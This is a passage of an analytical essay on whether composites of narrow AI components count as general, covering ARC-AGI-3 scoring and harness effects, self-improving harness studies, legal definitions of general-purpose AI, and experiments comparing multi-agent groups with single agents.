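What a model learns in this way may disappear when the session ends. Suppose that the learning composite needs 100 new examples of a task in every session. After ten sessions it has used 1,000 examples, as many as the engineers needed to build a permanent component, and any further session takes it past that number. Reusing the first 100 examples in each session would avoid this, but it would require a memory that lasts between sessions or a user who keeps the examples.

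The reply also does little to support the generality of collections of narrow parts, because all these results come from single models that were already fairly general. A chess program can remember the moves of the current game, but that memory only helps it play chess. If one component is a language model, it may supply nearly all of the composite's ability to learn new tasks and most of its coverage.

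### Schooling and tools

A critic could say that the builder view also denies generality to people, since schools teach them and evolution shaped their brains. Applied without limit, the view would attribute the engineers' generality to their teachers, and eventually to natural selection.

Schooling poses little problem for this view. A teacher supplies explanations, exercises and corrections, which all count as experience in Chollet's measure, and the pupil has to turn them into a skill. Years of schooling may therefore show that a person learned slowly, but not that somebody else did the learning. Installing a component supplies the skill itself, which no teacher can do for a pupil. Drexler lists this among the basic differences between people and AI systems, since people pass on knowledge by instruction and study while software can download it.

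Evolution is a harder case. Chollet treats it as the human counterpart of a developer, and he counts the knowledge it supplied in advance as priors. These include basic expectations about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and space. People still generalise far beyond them, since they can solve problems in linear algebra that their ancestors never faced. Chollet does not count inborn learning strategies against anyone, because he regards them as intelligence itself. If the same exemption applies to machines, a machine gains generality of its own when engineers give it a good learning algorithm, but not when they install a chess component. Generality then belongs to whatever turns experience into new skills, and there is no need to trace it back to the learner's maker.

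Tools are closer to the components of a composite. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is one of Chollet's examples of a task that exceeds human working memory, but anyone with a calculator can do it. He accepts that external resources make people more general, though only incrementally. The calculator's makers supplied the arithmetic, while the person learned when to use the calculator and which numbers to enter. A composite that found a new component and learned when to call it would deserve the same credit as that person. If its engineers chose the component and rewrote the router, they would deserve the credit. A fair comparison should also give the person and the composite the same access to help, because a test that allows the composite thirty components but makes the person work from memory measures the tools as well as the learners.

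## Where the line around the system is drawn, in tests and in law

The test score of a composite with thirty components depends on how many of them the tester counts as part of the system, just as a person's score depends on whether the tester counts their calculator. The four views disagree about what to count. On the coverage view, the system is the components and a router. The integration view adds whatever carries work between them, which in practice is often a harness. The world-model view includes the memory that keeps track of the environment, wherever it is stored. On the builder view, leaving out the engineers or the learning algorithm leaves out the generality. When users pick the component themselves, the tester also has to decide whether to count them.

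Recent tests, nearly all on general language models, show how much a score can change when only the boundary of the system changes. Legal and policy definitions are more useful for collections of narrow programs, because anyone can apply them to a composite that nobody has built.

### A benchmark that tries to exclude preparation

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of 135 small games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and takes one action per turn from a short list, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The Foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 private.

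The score compares the system with people who were also playing for the first time. If a typical successful player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the system takes $a$, the level is worth

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the human figure. A system that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels weigh more, so a system that finishes four levels out of five can score at most 67 per cent on that game. The final score is the average over all the games.

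Only actions that affect the game count in scoring. Reasoning steps and tool calls do not, so a composite could send any number of messages between its components without lowering its score. The leaderboard shows the money spent on each run separately, and most of the integration cost would appear only there.

The Foundation wants the official score to reflect how a system handles problems nobody designed or trained it for, so it tries to exclude two kinds of preparation. The first is preparation for particular games. In an extreme example, a harness the Foundation released scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying recorded human play. The second is preparation for this type of game in general, such as training on thousands of similar games or writing good strategies into the harness. This follows an argument by Chollet, one of the benchmark's designers, about who deserves the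 credit for a skill.

The Foundation also had some evidence from harnesses that it hired researchers to build around three public games. It tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which had not been used to build them. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. On another game it scored 0.0 per cent with and without the harness. Two games are limited evidence, but the Foundation reports the same split between very good and very bad results across the set. Opus 4.6 could solve the first game with the right support, so its score of zero there reflects both the model and a very bare interface.

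One of the harnesses from before the launch, Symbolica AI's Arcgentica, was a composite. Its orchestrator never touches the game and delegates to specialised subagents that return short summaries. It solved all three public games available at the time. A harness built for the benchmark, as this one was, can appear only on a community leaderboard, where people report their own scores and the Foundation does not check them by default.

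The closest to a narrow system was StochasticGoose, which won a 2025 preview competition with 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It was a small image-processing network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen, and it used a guided search to find winning moves. Its builders made it for this benchmark, so the official rules would exclude it too.

In practice the Foundation draws the line at the API, the interface through which outsiders send requests to a model. It gives models no tools of its own, but it accepts that a provider may be running tools behind the API that outsiders cannot see. If a company put thirty components and a router there, the Foundation would test them as one model. It expects something like this, since it thinks the best general ideas from harnesses will end up inside commercial models. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a way of prompting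 models from outside, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

### One model, two scores

Official scores were originally meant to use no harness. Even then, each model received a short standard prompt, and its whole reply carried over to its next turn, which gave it a simple form of memory. By September 2026 the Foundation was publishing results under two conditions, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model has to write anything it will need later into visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

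The table gives Astra's scores on the 55 semi-private games and the cost of each run. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness, and the run was cheaper. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and the Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes results from both, labeled by harness. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't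 claim that Astra is AGI.

The labels matter because the figures are reported without them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9 per cent. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared this with the 7.8 per cent that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. OpenAI had already objected to the Standard figure for Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) credited the gain to retaining the model's reasoning and compressing old turns. So part of the gap between 7.8 and 99.9 comes from a better model and part from drawing the line around the system differently, and the two figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

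Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, took the gap between the harnesses apart for another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four games. He changed one piece at a time:

| Configuration | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Standard: drops the oldest turns when the history gets too long | 9.2 |
| Summarises old turns instead of dropping them | 63.1 |
| Same, without the instruction to keep notes | 36.3 |
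| Provider Adapter: summarises and replays the model's own reasoning, no note instruction | 71.8 |

Replacing lost turns with a summary recovered 86 per cent of the gap, without access to the model's hidden reasoning. Lencevicius acknowledges that this is weak evidence. He counted one run per game and configuration, and he chose games where the published gap was large. Two runs of the same configuration on one game scored 58 and 18. The evidence that the summary helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 86 per cent figure.

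In the terms used for composites, the harness here handles a handoff from the model at one turn to the same model at a later turn. Lencevicius also ran a controlled test of what happens when that handoff loses information, using short episodes in which a model sees a fact early and needs it after the harness has dropped the early turns. The model succeeded in 200 out of 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, and in 15 when it could not, which is about what guessing would give. Similarly, a composite should keep working despite losing a good deal of information if its components can ask for a message again, but probably won't if they pass on a conclusion only once.

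### One agent in three environments

A tester could draw the line by counting whatever stays the same across environments as part of the agent, and whatever somebody rewrites for each new one as preparation. Rodionov (2026) used this approach in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*. He ran one agent, built around OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same code, prompts and tools on ARC-AGI-3, on a set of labyrinths called AGI Maze, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line jobs.

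He then changed one instruction. Instead of continuing until it had completed the task, the agent was to keep working while it could proceed confidently, and to stop and report if it met a problem or wasn't sure what to do. A short script answered the reports by reminding the agent of its goal, suggesting it reread the description of the environment if necessary, and telling it to carry on. The script gave no other advice.

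This raised the mean score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 1.4 to 7.3 points in all four combinations of model and reasoning effort. On AGI Maze it helped in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench the changes were small and went in both directions. The AGI Maze gains are the most persuasive because Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 and didn't use AGI Maze results to choose it.

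He also measured how much it helped to prepare an agent for one environment. He compared the general agent with an older agent he had built for ARC-AGI-3, which sorts what it has seen by level and attempt and must keep a written account of how the game works. He also tested an intermediate version, which was the general agent with one added script. The script restarted the level whenever a game ended in failure, and the agent could no longer make that decision itself.

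| Model and effort | Original instruction | Stop and report | Plus scripted restart | Specialised agent | Share of gap the restart recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 | 34% |

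The restart rule closed 34 to 60 per cent of the gap between the general agent (with the stop-and-report instruction) and the specialised one, as the last column shows. The rule added no new information, since the description of the environment already explained when to restart. But the script applied it every time, whereas the model had to remember it. A fixed rule like this is about as narrow as a component can be, and here it substantially improved a general model's results.

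More computation may explain part of the gains. Every step up in score also cost more, and with GPT-5.5 at high effort the restart rule roughly tripled the cost. Rodionov can't tell how much of the gain came from better use of the same information and how much from extra reasoning. The agents also got some help from a written description of each environment, which he counts as part of the environment. For ARC-AGI-3, it included the objective and a small program for drawing the grids. He kept these descriptions fixed, so his comparisons between agents are fair, but his scores aren't comparable with those on the official leaderboard, where models get no such description and play private games.

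### Models that build their own harness

If the objection to harnesses is that people wrote them, a model could write its own, which would put the builder inside the line around the system. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested this on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They gave a model a nearly empty code repository and a standard coding tool, and it had to write a complete harness through which it would then play. The model played five development games, received the records, scores and costs, and revised its harness, then went through this cycle once more. Lehmann and Vahdati tested all three versions on the other 20 games, which gave the model no feedback. They ran the process 27 times, three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, and made no edits themselves.

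All 27 runs produced a working harness, with scores ranging from near zero to near the maximum. The revisions helped much less. After two of them, the average score had risen by 8.4 points on the five development games but by only 2.8 on the held-out games, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to 7.4, which is compatible with no improvement. Fifteen of the final harnesses did better on the held-out games than the models' first attempts, and twelve did worse. The models could have kept an earlier version, but they rewrote the code every time. Choosing the version with the best development score would have raised the held-out gain to 4.5 points, though Lehmann and Vahdati devised this rule after seeing the results.

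They also swapped builders and players in a few cases. Harnesses written by GPT-5.6 Sol did not help two weaker models, Terra and Luna, so those models' own play was holding them back. Harnesses written by Claude Sonnet still scored near zero even when Sol played, so Sonnet was failing as a builder. A composite's builder and its components can therefore fail separately, and a single score for the whole would not show which had failed.

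For some models, people still build better harnesses than the model builds for itself. Claude Opus 5's final harnesses averaged 40.0 on the held-out games, while the same model scored 100 on every public game in Tycho, a human-steered harness. The procedures differ, since Tycho's developers used the full public set to choose between versions and gave the model the complete record of its play. The gap may also shrink with stronger models. GPT-6 Astra's self-built harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6, although Lehmann and Vahdati reported that Astra's score on the official leaderboard was 99.9 as of 13 November 2026.

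The computing budget is also inside the line, because a system that revises its harness five times has also had five attempts at the task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave several methods the same budget on Terminal-Bench. Without access to the benchmark's own tests, having the model choose the best of its five independent attempts averaged 72.3 per cent across three models. Spending the budget on improving the harness gave 67.4 per cent, slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness. On ARC-AGI-3, however, revising the harness separately for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80 per cent. Wang and colleagues think that long games suit this method because they are unfamiliar and give feedback at every level. They also object that earlier studies improved harnesses using the same tests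 that determined the final score, which in effect made the answers part of the system.

All these composites are built around general models. A harness can help GPT-6 Astra retain results from ten turns earlier, but it can't give a chess program comparable help. If the package behind the menu were tested on ARC-AGI-3, its router would have no suitable component to choose, and the official rules would prohibit its engineers from adding one made for the test.

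### Thirty narrow models under three definitions

A hypothetical composite has thirty narrow models, including a chess program, a translator, a weather forecaster and a protein-folding model, with a router and handoffs between them. Most of the models do their own task as well as an expert would, and nothing in the composite learns after release. Whether it counts as general matters outside the laboratory because some laws and proposals impose duties on general systems that don't apply to narrow ones.

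The physicist Anthony Aguirre argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. One chapter, published online as *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, has a table of definitions. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines general-purpose AI models and general-purpose AI systems separately, and the European Commission issued guidelines on the models in July 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, regulates the developers of the largest "foundation models".

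| Definition | Operative words | Does it cover the composite? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human: narrow AI | "trained for a specific task or family of tasks" | Each component, yes; the whole, only loosely |
| Keep the Future Human: general-purpose AI | "adaptable to various tasks, including those not specifically trained for" | No |
| Keep the Future Human: full AGI | "with efficient learning and knowledge transfer" | No |
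| EU: general-purpose AI model | "displays significant generality"; "a wide range of distinct tasks" | No |
| EU: general-purpose AI system | "based on a general-purpose AI model" | No |
| California: foundation model | "Trained on a broad data set"; "Designed for generality of output"; "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | Probably not |

Increasing the composite from thirty components to three hundred would change nothing in the table, unless a court interpreted the Californian wording broadly. Unlike the coverage view, these definitions require something besides breadth.

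#### Aguirre's definitions

Aguirre's scheme counts a system as strong in generality if it has a wide scope, can do tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and has "significant ability to learn new tasks". The composite has only the wide scope. It fits none of his categories well, since thirty unrelated jobs are not really a family of tasks, but he says the categories mark points on a continuous spectrum. He describes full AGI as the intelligence that "large collections of top human experts would have if combined". His standard for a single machine is therefore also a composite, but one made of people, who can all learn.

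The boundary still affects how his proposals treat the composite. He sorts systems into risk tiers by how many of his three properties they have in strong form. The protein-folding model alone would be in the tier for one property, like AlphaFold, which he lists as strong in intelligence but not generality. The composite, whose router carries out long jobs without supervision, would also be strong in autonomy. Joining the parts would therefore move it up a tier without making it more general, and its developer would have to register with a national authority before training and undergo independent audits before release.

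Aguirre would also exempt "narrow" systems from his strict liability rules if they have a "fixed and quite limited scope of tasks". Each component of the composite would qualify on its own. The composite's scope is also fixed, but its owner and a regulator could easily disagree over whether thirty tasks are "quite limited".

His proposed limits on computation also depend on the boundary. He would count every computation that could have changed a given output, including the training of every neural network involved, back to the point where a person made a significant change to the input. Suppose training each component took $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a very large figure for a narrow model. If a user picks the chess program from a menu, the count for its move is about $4 \times 10^{25}$. If a trained router picks it, and the router learned by comparing the results of all thirty components,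 as SATzilla's did, the count for the same move is roughly $30 \times 4 \times 10^{25} = 1.2 \times 10^{27}$, which exceeds the cap of $10^{27}$ in his example regulation.

#### MuZero

Aguirre's essay gives MuZero as an example of general-purpose AI, and its appendix lists the system as strong in generality. MuZero, built by DeepMind, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without access to their rules. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that plays chess can't play Go. If the line is drawn around any one network, MuZero is as narrow as the chess program behind the menu. A system with all sixty networks behind a router would be an ordinary composite of narrow parts.

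The listing makes sense only if "MuZero" means the learning method, which can turn practice at a new game into a new network. Aguirre applies the builder view here without comment, in a table about AI systems. The thirty-model composite could come under the definition in a similar way. If its owners built MuZero's training method into it, so that it could make a new component for a new game, it would gain some ability to learn new tasks, though only where practice is easy to get and success is easy to score. Whether that ability would be "significant" in Aguirre's sense is debatable, but his listing of MuZero suggests he would say yes.

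#### The EU AI Act

The answer is the same under European law, but for a different reason. The Act distinguishes models from systems, and its preamble explains that models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The composite is therefore a system that contains thirty models, none of them general-purpose. It serves many purposes, as the definition of a general-purpose system requires, but it does not meet the definition because it is not "based on a general-purpose AI model".

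Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a model is likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The composite's translator might meet both conditions. However, the guidelines allow exceptions for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as a large model that only transcribes speech. A translator would presumably be excluded too, and chess programs and weather models clearly fall outside the definition.

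Swapping one component could change whether the Act treats the composite as a general-purpose system. Suppose the owners replace the router with a small general-purpose language model that reads each request and picks a specialist. One could argue that the composite is now based on a general-purpose model because it contains one. The Act's preamble suggests otherwise, since it describes a system as general-purpose when it can serve a variety of purposes "due to this integration", and this composite could already serve all its purposes before the swap. The case is unclear but realistic, because many developers would choose a language model for routing.

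The Act also doesn't define where one model ends and another begins. If the owners trained the thirty specialists together as parts of one network, like the pool of small networks in Drexler's translation example, they could call the result a single model. That model could have the same abilities as the composite, and it might well display significant generality. The composite is still subject to regulation, because the Act also regulates systems by use. For instance, if a component screened job applicants, the rules for high-risk systems would apply whether or not the composite was general.

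#### California's SB 53

Californian law defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The whole composite fits that description, so it could count as one model, which EU law makes difficult. To count as a foundation model, it would also have to meet three conditions. The thirty sets of training data may be broad when taken together, although no component learned from more than one of them. The owners may well have designed the package for generality of output, and their advertising could be used as evidence that they did. Adaptability is the hardest condition to meet, because the composite can do thirty tasks and has no way to adapt to another.

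Most of the law's duties apply to a foundation model only if its training took more than $10^{26}$ operations. Each of the thirty components took $4 \times 10^{25}$, which is below the threshold, but their combined total is twelve times the threshold. The law counts later fine-tuning and other modifications toward a model's total, but it has no rule for adding up separately trained models. If a court treated the composite as one model, it would have to decide whether to add up the operations used to train its components.

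### What a test report should state

Most of the confusion in these cases comes from a score or a label that arrives without its boundary. A report on a composite could avoid this by giving the following details:

- **The components and the router.** The report should list them, say whether any component is a general model, and say who or what chose the component for each task.
- **The harness.** It should say what the system could remember between turns and give the score under at least one simpler arrangement, as ARC Prize now does.
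- **What stayed the same.** It should list anything that somebody changed between one kind of task and another, including the descriptions and helper programs that came with the tasks.
- **Who had seen the tasks.** This covers the engineers as well as the system, and any feedback the system received from the test itself. Scores on tasks that guided development belong in a separate column from scores on held-out tasks.
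- **The budget.** The report should include the cost of building and revising the system as well as the cost of running it, the number of attempts, and how much the score varies when nothing changes. Ten runs of one unchanged harness in Lehmann and Vahdati's study had a standard deviation of 4.0 points, more than the average gain from two revisions.
- **What happens with a new task.** It should say whether the system can add a component or a skill by itself, and otherwise how much work its engineers have to do.

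## Whether combined parts do more than the parts alone

A composite can outscore its best component simply by using more computation. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily this happens on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests. Several published agents add elaborate procedures to a language model for debugging its code or searching through alternative solutions. The paper compared them with a simple method called warming, which runs the same model again, up to five times and with slightly more randomness each time, whenever its program fails the example tests.

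| Method | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4 with warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| GPT-4 with a debugging procedure (LDB) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| GPT-4 with a search over solutions (LATS) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Escalation from a small model up to GPT-4 | 85.0% | $0.27 |

The debugging procedure did no better than warming and cost more than twice as much. The last row shows a composite of four models. A small model tries each problem, and stronger ones take over only if its program fails the example tests. The composite solved fewer problems than GPT-4, one of its components, but cost about a seventh as much. It probably solved fewer because a weak model's program can pass the example tests and still be wrong, in which case GPT-4 never gets the problem.

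A fair test of whether combining parts helps has to give the combined system and each part alone the same budget. Most such tests use groups of language models, each of which is already general.

### Groups against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran one of the largest comparisons of this kind. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same and changed only how the agents worked together:

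- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the work among three agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

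They tested these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and with eight models on two more, for 260 configurations in total. The table gives a single agent's average success rate and the relative change from that rate for the best and worst kinds of group.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
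| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

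The 80.8 per cent gain in finance was a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent of questions, and the 70 per cent loss in crafting was a fall from 56.8 to 17.0. The average change over all the benchmarks and kinds of group was −0.3 per cent, which doesn't reflect these large differences.

None of these results is superadditive in the sense of beating the sum of the components' scores. Three agents that each answer 34.9 per cent of the finance questions have scores that add up to more than 100, which no group could beat. For copies of one model, a better test is whether the group solves tasks that no member could solve alone, and the finance result doesn't show whether it does. If three agents each tried every question independently with a 34.9 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed on about 72 per cent of them. A perfect judge picking among their answers would then beat the centralised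 group's 63.1 per cent without any division of labour. Real copies of a model tend to fail on the same questions, and each member of the group had a smaller budget than the single agent, so 72 per cent is probably too high. But it is far enough above 63.1 that the gain could come partly from having several tries.

### Why finance gained and crafting lost

Kim and colleagues read the records of individual runs to see what the groups had done. In finance, a single agent searched the news, opened some company filings and continued one step at a time, but its research was too narrow. In a centralised group, one agent researched news and regulation, another the filings and a third the effects on operations, without having to wait for each other. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

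A single agent needs three steps to craft a diorite wall in Minecraft: look up the recipe, move six blocks of diorite into the grid, and craft. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third to do the crafting, although only the third job was necessary.

When the token budget is fixed, unnecessary jobs use up tokens needed for the task. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, centralised groups 27.7 and hybrid groups 44.3, which leaves about 670, 170 and 110 tokens per turn respectively. In a crafting task, agents must keep track of which steps are finished and what each one used up, and they may have few tokens left for this after writing their messages.

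The budgets may not have been equal in practice, though. Kim and colleagues report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralised groups. Overall success rates were almost the same (46.6 and 46.3 per cent), so the centralised groups must have used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the matched budget left out some of the messages. If so, part of the gain in finance may have come from extra computation, while the losses in crafting happened despite it.

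The other part of the mechanism is the loss of information in messages. A single agent has its whole history available at every step, but a member of a group gets only what the others chose to write down. Kim and colleagues also report that agents' pictures of the environment overlap by only 34 per cent after 10 interactions, which would be direct evidence for the world-model view. But they credit the figure to the 2025 journal version of *AI Agents That Matter*, and the main text of the July 2024 version does not contain it. The experiments in the 2024 version measure the accuracy and cost of agents and do not compare what the members of a group believe. The figure may come from the later version, but it shouldn't count for much without an account of how it was measured.

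Better evidence comes from an experiment by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026). *The Collaboration Tax* took 32 tasks that one language model can usually solve alone and gave each of two copies half of the facts. The copies could exchange up to 50 messages before answering, while the same model working alone with all the facts got one answer and one chance to revise it. The pair still scored lower in the great majority of cases. The weakest of the 11 models lost about half of their solo score, and more capable models lost less. Every model lost the most on spatial tasks such as finding a route, less on questions about relationships, and the least on puzzles with constraints to satisfy.

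Sun and colleagues traced the failures to what happened in the conversation:

- An agent stated something that neither half of the facts supported.
- Nobody asked the partner for a missing fact.
- Nobody wrote out the combined picture before deciding.
- The partner accepted the answer without working it out again.

Most failed conversations contained at least two of these four problems. Instructions that addressed all four recovered a substantial part of the loss, which suggests that the models could do the reasoning but were poor at sharing information.

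Whether a pair of agents that each have half of the facts is superadditive depends on the baseline. Neither half is enough to determine the answer, so a pair that succeeds has done something that neither agent could reliably do with its own half. The same pair does worse than one agent that has all the facts. Sun and colleagues use this second baseline and prove that a positive loss means the pair fails to match its better member. Matching the better member is a weaker requirement than superadditivity in the sense of beating the members' sum, and language models mostly failed to meet it. With narrow components, the second baseline often doesn't exist. For example, no single component could both read the Russian chess manual and analyse the position, whatever information it had.

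### The 45 per cent threshold and the error figures

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents lowers the score once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. Their estimate comes from a statistical model that predicts a configuration's success rate from the language model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. The threshold is plausible, since a strong single agent leaves less room for improvement while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

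Kim and colleagues' own benchmarks include exceptions to the rule. Single agents scored 62.9 per cent on Workbench, yet debating groups still did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench, single agents scored only 34.4 per cent, yet centralised groups did much worse. Kim and colleagues also checked the rule against 16 combinations of model and benchmark, using SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it held for 94 per cent of them. However, each score in that check comes from only 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

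The statistical evidence for the rule is also weaker than it looks. The term that expresses the rule multiplies the single agent's score by a measure of the number of agents. If all 260 configurations count as independent, its p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance if there were none, is 0.004. But the configurations come from only six benchmarks, and allowing for that raises the p-value to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Kim and colleagues still call the threshold their most robust finding because a different term, the single agent's score alone, has a p-value of 0.004 after the adjustment. That term's effect is positive, which shows that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for groups too, but this doesn't imply that the benefit of a group runs out.

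The full statistical model explains about 37 per cent of the variation in scores on held-out configurations. A simpler version with only general ability, tools and the number of agents explains 36 per cent, so the coordination measures add about one percentage point. The separate terms for overhead and for error amplification are statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results don't show that coordination is harmless, because Kim and colleagues estimated one value of each measure for each arrangement and used it on all six benchmarks. The model therefore can't account for a debate taking more messages on one kind of task than on another.

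They also say that the model picks the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out configurations. When they applied it to three newer models on the web-research benchmark, it recommended the hybrid group each time, but the best group was always either centralised or decentralised. A builder could reasonably use the model for a first guess about tasks like those in the study, and should then test the guess.

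Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised groups, whose orchestrator checks the work, by only 4.4. These factors estimate, from the records of each run, the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. Single agents failed 53.4 per cent of their tasks. Independent groups failed 63.0 per cent, or 1.18 times as many, and centralised groups failed 53.7 per cent, almost exactly the same as single agents.

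Checking seems to help with particular mistakes. In 24.1 per cent of cases, independent groups left out a necessary fact that had already come up, compared with 8.3 per cent for centralised groups. Hybrid groups, which had the most complicated communication rules, had coordination failures such as misread messages or conflicting assignments in 12.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent for centralised groups.

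### How many agents

The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to their averages that predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, while a single agent needs about seven. Most of their groups had three or four agents, so the figures for six and ten are extrapolations. In a small test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

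Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested groups of up to 32 agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, known for the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The agents were all based on one general model, Kimi K2, and worked as product manager, architect, engineer and project manager to build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library management system. In nearly every task, the number of tokens used per agent fell as the group grew to about eight agents, then rose.

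Wu and colleagues call this minimum the optimal number of agents, but it is a poor guide to choosing a group size because total token use kept rising as the group grew. Suppose one agent builds an application with 100,000 tokens and eight agents build the same application with 400,000. Tokens per agent have halved, but the customer pays four times as much. Eight agents would be worth it only if they built something better or finished sooner, and token counts don't measure either.

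The proposed remedy is a Surgical Team Model, based on an idea of Brooks's. A coordinator assigns specialised roles, collects the results and lets specialists message each other directly only when one depends on another. Its applications were competitive in quality with those of other frameworks, and it used a similar number of tokens but took longer to finish. Routing the work through a coordinator thus reduces the number of possible conversations but adds some waiting.

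### Specialists and generalists in a simulation

Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, used simple optimisers as agents instead of language models. Each agent adjusts some numbers, step by step, to raise the group's score on a mathematical function, and 30 functions stand in for different kinds of task. Every group controls 32 numbers in total, whether it has 2, 4, 8 or 16 agents.

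The agents differ in how many of the others they can interpret. Specialists can interpret few and generalists can interpret many, so neither word refers to the number of tasks an agent can do. A group of pure specialists has no connections. In a group of pure generalists, every agent can take every other agent's choices into account. Meluso and colleagues compared 18 patterns of connection, with 250 trials per task.

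On average, the pattern of connections among the agents had little effect on performance, about 0.07 standard deviations. It mattered much more for particular kinds of difficulty. The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, of having more connections and of spreading them more evenly among the agents.

| What makes the task difficult | More connections | Connections spread more evenly |
|---|---|---|
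| Generating useful new solutions | +0.87 | +0.77 |
| Choosing the best of many options | +0.97 | +1.10 |
| Coordinating decisions that depend on one another | +1.60 | +1.84 |
| Negotiating between conflicting aims | −0.55 | −0.68 |

Generalists did better at generating, choosing and coordinating. But when aims conflicted, the better groups consisted of specialists with a few generalists mediating between them. Meluso and colleagues suggest that agents who all understand one another may settle on a poor compromise before exploring the alternatives.

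How far an agent could search in one step also made a difference. The next table compares groups of eight agents with no connections to groups of eight in which all agents were connected. It gives the average score at the end of a run and the number of steps the group took to stop improving.

| Change allowed per step | Specialists, no connections | Generalists, all connected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the range | 0.956 in 11 steps | 0.896 in 14 steps |
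| 1% | 0.937 in 76 steps | 0.873 in 59 steps |
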